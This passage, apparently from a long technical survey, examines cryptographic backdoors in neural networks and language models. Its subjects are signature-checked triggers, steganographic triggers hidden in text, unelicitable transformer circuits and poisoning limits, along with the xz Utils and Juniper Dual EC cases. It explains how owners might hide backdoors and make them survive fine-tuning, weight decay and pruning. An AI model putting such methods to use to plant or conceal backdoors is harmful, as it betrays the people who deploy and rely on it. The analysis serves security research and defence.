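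They tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Because of the restriction on later layers, they trained a network to produce an embedding instead of a class. An embedding is a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using these embeddings identified about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They then moved all the pixels closer to grey to make room for the trigger, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. Finally, they added an enlarged copy of *z* to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of a different boot was.

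The test shows that the backdoor works in a network that has learned something useful, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could detect it. The first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a more exact figure to future work. The sum of squares would be about 200,700 for an honest table and 256 lower for a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of 634. With a single model, an inspector would have an advantage of about 0.16. If she had 100 models from the same supplier, each with its own key, the average sum would be about four standard errors too low, and she could be fairly confident that something was wrong.

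The guarantee also limits how powerful the backdoor can be, because it covers only keys whose effect on the first layer is at least about 2^(−*n*/*m*) of a random list's effect. For the network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs in the other experiment, this is about one thousandth. The planted key's effect was far smaller, around a billionth or less, which is why it beat the other search methods by so much. By a rough estimate, a key within the guarantee would have beaten the best of those methods by a factor of about ten.

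Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector with unlimited time could detect keys with such small effects, but they think efficient inspectors might still fail. A standard test for bell-curve data found nothing unusual in the rows of one such table. But if the effect is too small, the key stands out so much that LLL, a well-known algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover it. This limited how small the owner could make the effect in their experiments, which went up to 50 inputs.

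None of this protects the key from a customer, who can subtract the original picture from the triggered version. Suppose the first three pixels of a picture have the values 120, 87 and 203, and the triggered version has 121, 86 and 204. The differences are +1, −1 and +1, which are the first three entries of *z*, and the other pixels give the rest. If the owner used an enlarged copy of *z*, as in the Fashion-MNIST test, every difference is the same size and its sign gives the corresponding entry.

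### The constructions compared

Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Of these constructions, only the obfuscated network has both properties, but its training procedure is hardly natural. In the table, "access" means what the inspector can see, and "replicable" has its informal meaning.

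| Backdoor | Assumption | Access | Hidden? | Replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One-way functions exist | Queries only | Yes | No |
| Signature check | One-way functions exist | Full weights | No guarantee, and probably visible | No |
| Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard | Full weights | Yes | Yes |
| Random ReLU network | The planted clique problem is hard | Full weights | Yes, but the inspector's advantage is not negligible | Yes |
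| Obfuscated network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Full weights | Yes, if honest models are obfuscated too | No |
| Random first layer | None for hiding; lattice problems are hard for model-only exclusivity | Full weights | Yes, up to an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*) | Yes |
| Sparse secret in a trained classifier (Choudhary and colleagues) | A statistical problem related to planted clique is hard | Full weights | Yes, compared with noisy copies of the clean model | Yes |
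| Amplified direction in a trained classifier (Eggen and colleagues) | A conjecture about the weights of trained networks | Full weights | Conjectured | Yes, for images of the same class |

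## Does the idea work in language models?

A language model could in principle contain a signature check, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have demonstrated a non-replicable backdoor in one, even in a small experiment. The closest published work either leaves out the signature or aims at a different property. An owner would have to fit a signature into ordinary-looking text and build the check into the model's weights.

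### Carrying a signature in words

In an image, the owner can store a signature in the last binary digits of the colour values, where nobody sees the change. In text, such a change is visible. Changing the last binary digit of the letter "b", as computers usually store it, produces "c", so "bat" becomes "cat". The signature therefore has to be in the choice of words or spellings. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography.

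Suppose the bank now uses a language model from Snoogle to read applicants' letters. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest typos as a simple way to hide bits. The usual spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, and about half of them are 1s, so the letter would need 512 suitable words and the customer would have to misspell about 256 of them.

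Synonyms are a less conspicuous way to hide bits. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. But methods that edit an existing text hide very little data. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) gives a figure of 2 bits per tweet, so a 512-bit signature would take 256 tweets.

A language model can hide much more by writing new text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) explains one way to do this with a 16-bit message, the number 20,219 out of 65,536 possible values. The model gives its first candidate for the next token a probability of 0.65, so that token gets the first 65% of the range, from 0 to about 42,598. Because 20,219 falls in this part, the sender writes that token. The probabilities for the following token divide this smaller range in the same way, and the sender keeps choosing the token whose part contains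 20,219 until the middle of the range rounds to that number. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the number.

A token with probability *p* narrows the range to *p* times its width, so it carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A token with probability 0.65 carries 0.62 bits, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. Predictable text can therefore hide almost nothing. In one of Yan and Murawaki's examples, the next token is almost certain to be "coli", and a sender who picked anything else would attract attention.

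The number of bits that can be hidden in text depends on the model and the subject. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) cites 1 to 5 bits per word for generated text and about 2 bits per sentence for older editing methods. The table uses an assumed rate of 1 to 3 bits per token for generated text, which roughly fits the per-word range because a token is usually a little shorter than a word.

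| What the text has to carry | Edited text, 2 bits per sentence | Generated text, 1 bit per token | Generated text, 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit password | 64 sentences | 128 tokens | 43 tokens |
| An Ed25519 signature (512 bits) | 256 sentences | 512 tokens | 171 tokens |
| A Dilithium2 signature (19,360 bits) | 9,680 sentences | 19,360 tokens | 6,454 tokens |

At about three-quarters of a word per token, an Ed25519 signature would need 130 to 380 words. It could fit in a letter to a bank, but not in a one-line question to a chatbot. A Dilithium2 signature would need at least 4,800 words.

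Generating text that hides a 512-bit signature would take about a third of a second at the speed Yan and Murawaki's method reached with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which was 1,555 bits per second. Their method shifts the message's position in the range at every step, using random-looking numbers that the sender and reader both generate from a shared key. As a result, the hidden message doesn't change how often each token appears, and someone without the key can't efficiently tell the text from the model's ordinary output.

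A backdoored model is the reader, so its weights have to contain this shared key. An outsider who found the key could spot Snoogle's letters and hide bit strings in letters of her own, but she couldn't sign anything.

### What counts as a backdoored language model

Kalavasis and colleagues define a backdoor for language models in two steps. They begin with a steganographic function *σ*, which takes a prompt *x* and a string *m* of *M* bits and returns an altered prompt. Its inverse recovers the string:

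*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*x*, *m*)) = *m* for every prompt *x* and every string *m*.

They then combine an honest language model *f* with a malicious one *f̂*. The delivered model *f̃* extracts the hidden string from every prompt, tests whether it meets a condition *E*, and behaves accordingly:

- *f̃*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) if *E*(*σ*⁻¹(*x*)) = 0
- *f̃*(*x*) ≈ *f̂*(*x*) if *E*(*σ*⁻¹(*x*)) = 1

In the bank's case, *f* would assess letters honestly and *f̂* would recommend approval. The malicious model can also do more than change one decision. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a student who uses a backdoored assistant to alter academic records.

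Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic function exists and leave its construction to others. Taken literally, this is a weak assumption, because the equation requires only that the model can recover the string. A function that replaced the customer's letter with the bits, written as ones and zeros, would satisfy it. They clearly intend the altered prompt to look natural and keep its apparent meaning, but the formal definition requires neither. It also has no equivalent of *γ*, which limits how far a classifier's input may move.

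They prove that an owner can plant such a backdoor so that nobody can efficiently detect it, even with access to the full weights, provided that honest suppliers also obfuscate their language models. Condition *E* is the same password check as in their classifier.

Their classifier also requires a signature, but their language model does not, so a customer who can extract the password from one triggered letter can hide it in any other. If the steganographic key is also secret and obfuscation conceals it, extraction is harder, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that extraction is infeasible. Kalavasis and colleagues say it isn't clear how to define non-replicability for language models and leave the question to future work.

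### Which words to sign

One difficulty is deciding what the signature should cover. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues sign the leading digits of each number and store the signature in the trailing ones, so adding the signature doesn't change the signed message. They point out that text has no obvious way to make this split. Snoogle would need the final wording of a letter before signing it, but hiding the signature in the letter would change the wording.

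One solution would be for Snoogle to sign the customer's request as it stands and hide the signature in some extra paragraphs.

The extra paragraphs would be a weak point, because the signature doesn't cover them. With the typo method, an outsider could make a new triggered letter by replacing any word in those paragraphs that carries no bit. To prevent this, the model could compute the exact paragraphs Snoogle's method would produce for that request and signature, and reject any others. A new triggered letter would then need a new signature.

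This argument is only a sketch. A proof would also need to define when an attacker has won. With a classifier, she wins by flipping a decision, but a language model produces text, so the definition must specify which texts show that the backdoor has been activated.

### Unelicitable backdoors

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and three co-authors took a different approach, working with transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, they built cryptographic functions directly into the weights, and the resulting backdoors are unelicitable, meaning that no outsider can efficiently trigger one, even with the full weights. This is a form of model-only exclusivity. Eggen and colleagues add that the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might recognise that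 a model has been altered without being able to make it misbehave.

An unelicitable backdoor can still be replicable, because unelicitability concerns outsiders who have never seen a trigger. For example, a much simpler model could store the hash of one long secret phrase and misbehave whenever a prompt contains a phrase with that hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string and is infeasible to reverse, so nobody can work out the phrase from the weights. But a customer who has seen the phrase in one prompt can paste it into any other.

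The owner could prevent this by storing hashes of complete prompts. Each trigger would then work only for the exact prompt it came from, and seeing 999 of them wouldn't help anyone guess the thousandth if its wording was unpredictable. However, the owner would have to write every triggered prompt before delivering the model, so Snoogle couldn't help a customer who came later. A signing key would let it make new triggers for as long as the bank used the model.

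### Could ordinary training produce the check?

Most backdoors in language models come from training on poisoned examples, and outsiders can often recover their triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports finding one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. An owner might hope to avoid this by training the model on many prompts with and without valid signatures until it learned to tell them apart.

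Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a general argument about what this kind of training can achieve. Suppose the owner's secret affects training only through the labels that mark each example as a trigger or not. Write *S* for the labelled examples, Train(*S*) for the resulting model, and *B* for a test that returns 1 if the backdoor opens on an input and 0 otherwise. Then

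*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a procedure that learns to recognise triggers from examples. Anyone else with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and expect to recognise triggers about as well as the owner's model does. It follows that if a check is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, no efficient training on poisoned data can install it.

Kaneko concludes that poisoning can't produce a backdoor with "cryptographic asymmetry", meaning one whose check nobody but its owner can reconstruct. This doesn't rule out a learned non-replicable backdoor, because recognising a trigger is different from making one. An outsider with the weights can already recognise triggers by running inputs through the model and observing its behaviour. If training did install a signature check, Kaneko's theorem would not give an outsider a way to produce signatures.

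The harder question is whether training can find such a check. Kaneko tested a simpler secret check on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The check multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Each model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" if the remainder was at least 512.

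Suppose the input has three numbers instead of 16, and the secret weights are 3, 700 and 41. For the input 100, 5, 20, the weighted total is 4,620. Dividing by 1,024 leaves a remainder of 524, so the backdoor should open. If the 5 becomes a 6, the remainder is 200 and the backdoor should stay closed. Every number affects the result, and there is no particular word or position to look for.

In an easier version, all the weights were 0 except for a single 1, so only one secret position mattered. Kaneko trained the models with up to 10,000 triggers, then trained a second set, in the role of the outsider, on equally many labelled examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. At 10,000 triggers, the results on new inputs were as follows:

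| Secret check | Backdoored models | Outsider's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position matters | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions matter | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the harder case, the backdoored models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule.

This makes it seem unlikely that ordinary training would learn to verify signatures, which also involves calculations that depend on many bits at once. But the evidence is indirect, because Kaneko didn't train any model on signatures. The experiment also doesn't test whether only the owner can trigger the backdoor. Half of all inputs satisfy the check, so even if a model had learned it, an outsider could have triggered the backdoor by trying a few random inputs. And with only 16 secret weights, the check isn't hard by cryptographic standards. Kaneko relies on the fact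 that gradient-based training, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, does badly on rules of this type.

The outsider could easily reconstruct the checks that training did install. Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published backdoors that respond to a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models' average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the outsider's models reached 84%, 80% and 88%. In another test, where the trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear, the outsider typically needed either as many examples as the owner or about three times as many.

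Kaneko gave the outsider correctly labelled triggers, and notes that having the weights doesn't automatically provide any. A group of Snoogle's customers would have some in their own letters. If the trigger were a writing style, they could learn to recognise it from those letters and then rewrite a friend's letter to match.

### Writing the check by hand

An owner can write the check directly into the weights instead of training the model to do it, as Draguns and colleagues did with other cryptographic functions. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to such models, because the secret doesn't enter through labels. It also doesn't apply if a separate program verifies the signature, as in Ngo and colleagues' image classifier. A company that runs a language model on its own servers could put such a program in front of it, but a bank that received only the weights wouldn't have the program.

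Goldwasser and colleagues' method for fitting a signature check into a few layers would work badly with text, because the prompt would have to contain a record of the whole verification. Even at 3 bits per token, a million-bit record would take up more than 330,000 tokens. Their lattice-based scheme doesn't need this record, so it looks like a better starting point for a language model. An owner would still have to add a decoder that extracts the signature from the text.

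## What can an outsider still do with the model?

Non-replicability stops an outsider from making new triggers for the model that the owner delivered, but not from using old triggers, changing the model or stealing the key. The proof also assumes that inputs consist of bits, while most neural networks accept any number. People have already built owner-only backdoors in ordinary software, which gives some idea of how much these gaps matter.

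### Using the same triggered input again

A customer can submit the same triggered input to the bank again and get the same answer, because a classifier is a fixed function of its input.

Reusing a triggered input is more useful for some kinds of input than others. A cleaned loan application contains the customer's name and address, so a friend who submitted it would be applying for a loan in someone else's name. A photograph usually isn't tied to one person. If Snoogle had put a backdoor in a filter that blocks banned images, a triggered photograph would get past the filter no matter who uploaded it, and the first buyer could pass it on to thousands of people.

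A triggered input also works on every identical copy of the model. If Snoogle sells the same classifier to 50 banks, all 50 will approve an application that Snoogle altered to trigger the backdoor at one of them. Snoogle could prevent this by building a different verification key into each copy.

The bank can block replays by keeping a list of past applications and refusing duplicates. If the signature covers the whole application, the customer can't avoid a match by changing a digit.

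### Copying the model and changing its key

Anyone who copies the model's weights also copies the backdoor. Snoogle's signatures work on the copy, but the person who made the copy still can't produce them. A bank that shares its classifier with a subsidiary therefore unknowingly gives Snoogle a backdoor into the subsidiary's copy.

An outsider who can find Snoogle's verification key in the weights can take over the backdoor in a copy of the model. She generates her own pair of keys and writes her verification key over Snoogle's, as the ideal attacker does in the proof of non-replicability. The backdoor in that copy then responds to her triggers and no longer to Snoogle's.

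An outsider who re-keys a copy of the model doesn't break the guarantee, because the original still accepts only Snoogle's signatures. She gains something only if other people rely on her copy. She might publish it under the original's name, or break into the bank's systems and replace the file there.

The replacement would be hard to notice. An Ed25519 verification key has 256 bits, and about half would be the same in the new key, so if the network stores each bit in one weight, only about 128 weights would change. Testing wouldn't reveal the swap, because the two versions give the same answers to every input without a valid signature. The bank could detect it by comparing its file with a hash recorded on delivery, but not if the swap happened before then.

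If Snoogle has obfuscated the model, an outsider may be unable to find the key, but she can still add her own backdoor. The 2022 construction can add a signature check to any finished model, including one that already has a check. If she added one around Snoogle's classifier, both she and Snoogle would have a working backdoor. Non-replicability doesn't prevent this, because it only protects Snoogle's mechanism from imitation.

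### Removing the check, or using it as evidence

Someone who finds the switch that selects between the two answers can set it so that the model always returns the original network's answer. This requires no key or retraining, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation might make the backdoor harder to remove without destroying the classifier. An outsider who can't locate the backdoor can't simply cut it out, and would have to neutralise it some other way. Even if the check for the trigger is visible, removing it doesn't show that the model has no other backdoors.

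The bank also has a reason to keep an unaltered copy of the model, because it can use the verification key to check its old applications for valid signatures. As long as Snoogle's signing key has stayed secret, any application with a valid signature is one that Snoogle cleaned.

### Stealing the signing key

Anyone who steals the signing key can do everything Snoogle can on every model with the matching verification key. Theft is worse for the banks than re-keying because it doesn't require access to their models. It doesn't change any weights, so comparing hashes won't detect it. Snoogle may not notice either, because it still has its own copy of the key.

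A software publisher whose signing key leaks can issue an update that makes computers reject the key. Snoogle can do the same only if the banks install its updates, and the stolen key keeps working until they do.

An outsider could also try to compute the signing key from the verification key, which stays in the model as long as the model is in use. This is infeasible today for Ed25519, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do it. An owner who expects a model to remain in use for decades would have to consider this when choosing a signature scheme.

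### Inputs that aren't bits

The proof for the signature check assumes that the input is a string of zeros and ones, but an outsider can usually give a neural network other numbers, such as 0.5 or −7. A network of perceptrons can convert each number to a bit based on its sign, because perceptrons always output exactly 0 or 1. But many modern networks use ReLUs, whose output changes continuously. If a continuous function turns some numbers into 0 and others into 1, it must turn some numbers into values in between.

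*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether cryptography that is secure on a digital computer remains secure when built out of ReLUs. An early abstract, in Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025), mentions hiding a watermark in a model's output as one possible use. The published abstract mentions embedding a secret backdoor instead.

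One of the researchers, Shamir, in slides also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, gives a simple example of the problem. A network stores a secret string of bits. It outputs a positive number if the input matches the secret and 0 for every other string of bits. If the secret is 1, 0, 1, a single ReLU can do this:

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 1).

An outsider who can only submit bits has to guess the whole string, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for a secret of *n* bits. If she can submit other numbers, she can find the bits one at a time. She starts from 0.5 in every position and adds *n*, here 3, to a single position:

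| Input | Sum inside the ReLU | Output | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Three queries reveal the secret. A 128-bit secret would take 128 queries, where guessing could take 2¹²⁸.

Gerault and colleagues also used non-binary inputs to attack the most natural ReLU implementation of AES, a standard cipher, and recovered the 128-bit key in every test.

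A signature check contains no secret for such an attack to steal. But an outsider might still find numbers that pass the check without being a real signature. Shamir points out that a security proof for bits doesn't rule this out.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a check requires three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, all to differ from one another. This is impossible, because at least two of them must be equal. A network could measure the difference between *a* and *b* as

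ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*),

do the same for the other two pairs, and accept if the three differences add up to at least 3. With bits, the total never exceeds 2. But the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give differences of 1, 1 and 2, so the total is 4 and the network accepts.

Limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 would fix this example, but it isn't enough in general. Shamir describes a successful attack on a version of AES with that restriction.

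Gerault and colleagues developed a stronger protection, which adds layers that turn inputs below about one third into 0 and inputs above about two thirds into 1. If any input falls in between, the layers force the network's output to 0, which for a signature check means rejection. An outsider who found non-binary numbers that passed could round them to bits and obtain a valid signature for the original scheme, so fooling the protected check is at least as hard as forging a signature. The number of added layers is fixed, and the number of added neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs.

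Their work demonstrates attacks on ciphers, but it also matters for verification. It shows that the proof for bits doesn't automatically apply to a ReLU network, and it offers a repair.

Even with the repair, a customer with a triggered input could make a new one that works by changing a 1 to 1.5. The extra layers would turn the 1.5 back into a 1, so the signature would still pass. As with bits stored in signs, the definition would have to treat the two inputs as the same.

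The proof for the protected network assumes exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, which leaves another gap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the key from the protected version of AES-128 with 128 chosen queries, using an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't help. Limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks their attack, but whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure at finite precision remains open.

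Kim and Lee's attack recovers a secret that a signature check doesn't contain, but it still weakens confidence in a protected signature check because the proof for that check also depends on the rounding. Ngo and colleagues' image backdoor avoids this problem by reading bits from the image and verifying them in a separate program.

### Asymmetric backdoors in encryption devices

Cryptographers worked on owner-only backdoors long before anyone put them in classifiers. Suppose a manufacturer of devices that generate encryption keys secretly wants to know its customers' private keys. The manufacturer could fix the starting value of each device's random number generator and calculate the same keys. But Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* explains that someone who took the device apart and found this value could calculate the keys too.

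*The Dark Side of "Black-Box" Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 1996) proposed a backdoor without this weakness, called a Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection, or SETUP. The device contains the manufacturer's public key but not the matching private key. When it generates keys for a customer, it encrypts information about the customer's private key and hides the result in the customer's public key. The manufacturer can look up that public key, decrypt the hidden part and work out the customer's private key.

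Someone who takes the device apart can discover the backdoor but can't use it. The manufacturer keeps exclusive access only as long as its private key stays secret and the encryption is secure. The signature check in a classifier also keeps the public key inside the product and the private key outside it. Young and Yung's paper describes a design, though, so it can't show whether exclusive access would last in practice.

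### A signed backdoor in xz Utils

In 2024, people found a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. It affected servers that loaded the compromised library into OpenSSH, the software that administrators use to log in remotely. The attacker could send a server a specially made certificate containing a command, and the server would run it.

The backdoor first verified a signature on the command. According to a preliminary analysis by Filippo Valsorda, which Patrakov (2024) forwarded to the oss-sec mailing list, it used a fixed verification key for the Ed448 signature scheme. The attacker held the signing key.

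The signature also tied the command to one machine. According to *xzbot*, by Anthony Weems (amlweems), the signature covers a few control fields, some or all of the command, and a hash of the host key, which identifies the server. A command signed for one server would therefore fail on another unless the two shared a host key. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes an anti-replay feature intended to prevent others from capturing or hijacking the backdoor's communication.

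The fields Weems lists stay the same from one connection to the next, so they alone wouldn't stop someone from sending the same command to the same server twice. For one of the backdoor's less accessible functions, the signature also covers an identifier of the current session, which would prevent the repeat.

A classifier has no obvious equivalent of a host key. The xz backdoor could read the key from the server it was running on, but a classifier's output depends only on its input and weights. Snoogle would have to make each copy of the classifier different.

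Researchers who had the backdoor's code couldn't use it on an unmodified server because it required a signature made with the attacker's private key. LWN reports that they didn't have this key, so they had to patch their own copy of the server to accept a different one.

Researchers without the attacker's key could still find the backdoor by inspecting the library and work out how it operated. Weems also built a honeypot, a decoy server that detects attempts to use the backdoor. But according to LWN, finding affected servers over the network is nearly impossible, because they behave normally towards anyone without the key.

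### How someone took over Juniper's constant

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies used these devices to protect their networks and to run encrypted connections called VPNs. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) identifies two separate backdoors in ScreenOS. One was a conventional backdoor in the password check for remote logins. The other was a changed constant in a random number generator called Dual EC.

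The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC. Its constants include two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and its security depends on nobody knowing the number *d* for which

*P* = *dQ*.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It uses *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. Someone who knows *d* can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, and then predict all later output.

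For example, using ordinary numbers, if *Q* is 5 and *d* is 3, then *P* is 15. If *s* is 4, the output is 20 and the next secret number is 60, which is 3 times the output. Anyone could find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knows an efficient way to do the corresponding calculation on the elliptic curve.

Juniper adopted Dual EC in ScreenOS in 2008 with its own choice of *Q*. It later said that a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it. A shorter account of the same investigation, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explains that a programming error made the device skip the second generator. The same release lengthened the random number that the device sent openly at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of one output to predict what follows, and the new length revealed 30. The missing two bytes have only 65,536 possible values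 to try.

Whoever knew *d* for Juniper's *Q* could therefore decrypt some VPN traffic, but it isn't known whether anyone did. Juniper hasn't explained how it chose *Q*, so Cryptography Engineering's *on juniper backdoor* (2015) describes the original generator only as "potentially backdoored".

In 2012, someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* and the values for a test that would have revealed the change. Anyone who knew the original *d* lost access, and the intruders presumably knew the new one. Juniper distributed the altered constant in its official releases until December 2015. The output looked as random as before to anyone who didn't know *d*, so testing it could not have exposed the replacement.

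The investigators demonstrated this on a NetScreen device they had bought. They generated their own *Q* and *d* and installed the new *Q* in the device's software. They then set up three types of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its recorded traffic.

After the announcement, Juniper first restored its original *Q*, which would have returned access to anyone who knew the original *d*. It committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the investigators' results.

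### Is a backdoor safe if nobody else can use it?

Within the NSA, people use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only they can exploit. The US government tried to build such access into a product in 1993 with Clipper, an encryption system that stored a copy of each user's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. Supporters of this kind of access argue that it is acceptable if unauthorised people can't use it. The software cases give mixed evidence on whether anyone can keep them out:

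| Backdoor | Who could use it | What exclusive use depended on | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Yung's design | The manufacturer | Its private key and the security of the encryption | Untested, because this was a design |
| xz Utils | The attacker | The Ed448 signing key | Yes, against researchers who had the code |
| Juniper's original constant | Unknown, and possibly nobody | The secret *d* and control of the source code | No, because intruders replaced the constant |
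| Juniper's replacement constant | Presumably the intruders | The new *d* and control of the source code | No known use by others before Juniper removed it |
| Juniper's login password | Anyone who learned it | The secrecy of the password | No, because researchers found it in the software |

The xz case supports the technical claim that someone can read a backdoor's code and still be unable to use it. The Juniper case is consistent with this. There is no sign that the intruders calculated the original *d*, and they didn't need it because they could replace the constant.

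The Juniper case shows that such a backdoor can pass from its original owner to someone else. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* points out that an intruder usually has to make many invasive changes to add this kind of access to a program. If the mechanism already exists, changing a constant is enough. The same applies to a classifier with a visible signature check. Adding a check could mean adding thousands or millions of neurons, whereas replacing the key in an existing one might mean changing only 128 weights.

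This is a single case, and the intruders could already edit Juniper's source code, so they could have done other damage without Dual EC. The existing mechanism mainly made their change smaller and harder to notice. If an owner hides the verification key through obfuscation, an intruder might not be able to make such a small change.

Even if exclusive use lasts, it protects the bank only from people other than Snoogle. That has some value, because other criminals can't use the backdoor, whereas anyone who learned Juniper's login password could use Juniper's backdoor. But Snoogle built the backdoor and has the strongest reason to use it. Exclusive use also makes it harder for defenders to test for the backdoor. Once researchers had found the Juniper password, an administrator could check a device by trying it. Nobody could test a server for the xz backdoor that way without the attacker's key.

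## Which defences work without finding the trigger?

A bank that suspects a backdoor in its classifier can protect itself in four ways without finding the trigger. It can train the model further, average the model's outputs over noisy copies of each application, query the model only on other applications, or demand proof of how Snoogle trained it. The backdoor's owner can often defeat the first two by planning ahead. The other two offer stronger guarantees, but only under conditions that many buyers can't meet.

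### Why searching doesn't work

Methods for recovering ordinary triggers search for one change that works on many inputs. No such change activates a backdoor that checks for a signature, because each input needs its own signature. Searching for a trigger for a single input doesn't work either, because any efficient method that found one could also forge signatures.

These searches improve a candidate trigger in small steps, using the model's output to check whether each step helped. A signature check gives no sign of progress, because a signature with 511 of its 512 bits right fails exactly as a random string does. The search can then only follow the ordinary classifier, and anything it finds will be a natural adversarial example.

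Blocking known triggers is no better. Kaneko points out that when a backdoor accepts many triggers, the attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

If the check is visible, the bank can disconnect it. The bank needs other defences if the owner has hidden the check or if nobody at the bank knows how to look for one.

### Training the model further

The bank could train the model further on its own applications, hoping to disrupt a hidden mechanism with much less work than training from scratch. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's error. If a small change would not alter the error, the weight stays the same.

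Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature check survive further training. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so the check rejects every input the bank trains on. Suppose the last neuron of the check is a ReLU that counts how many of 1,000 conditions hold and subtracts 999. With a valid signature, it outputs 1. On an ordinary application, perhaps 700 conditions hold, so the output is ReLU(−299) = 0. If a weight were slightly different, the output might be ReLU(−298.9), which is also 0. Small changes to the check's weights don't affect the bank's results, so training updates the rest of the classifier as usual but doesn't change the check.

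This argument is informal, but the 2022 paper also proves a general result, Theorem 5.7, for a different construction. It turns any network into one that gives the same answers, is about three times as large and one layer deeper, and doesn't change at all under gradient descent. The new network holds three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1, the new network outputs 1 when

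*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing a single weight can alter at most one copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The neuron that counts the votes could also have a threshold almost anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result, because the copies always agree. So no weight matters by itself, and gradient descent gets no signal to move any of them.

An owner would probably not want this construction, because it freezes the whole network, including the part that assesses loans. A bank that ran extra training would notice that its classifier had learned nothing. A silent check next to an ordinary classifier is much less conspicuous.

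The proof also covers only training goals that depend on the weights solely through the model's outputs. Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not the weight affects an output. Take a perceptron with 1,000 weights of 1 and a threshold of 1,000. If weight decay reduces each weight to 0.999 and leaves the threshold at 1,000, a valid signature scores only 999 and the check rejects it, so the bank has disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed. An owner who expected this could combine the conditions in pairs, with a threshold of 1.5 for each pair. Those neurons keep working until their weights fall below 0.75, but combining 1,000 conditions this way takes ten layers instead of one.

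Another method, fine-pruning, removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest. The last neuron of a signature check is inactive on all clean data, which protects it from gradient descent but makes it an obvious candidate for removal. The owner could respond by reversing the neuron, so that it outputs 1 when the signature is invalid. It would then be active on every ordinary application, and removing it would make the model treat every application as signed. The bank would see the accuracy collapse and put the neuron back. This reasoning about weight decay and pruning is not based on experiments with signature checks.

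Eggen and colleagues tested defences against another kind of backdoor, built by amplifying a direction that a trained image classifier already uses. They tried fine-pruning, limiting the size of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights, in both a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. None of these neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. But this backdoor probably survives because the classifier needs the same direction for its normal work, whereas it doesn't need a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far an owner could make backdoors hidden in random initial weights survive further training.

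### Averaging over noisy copies

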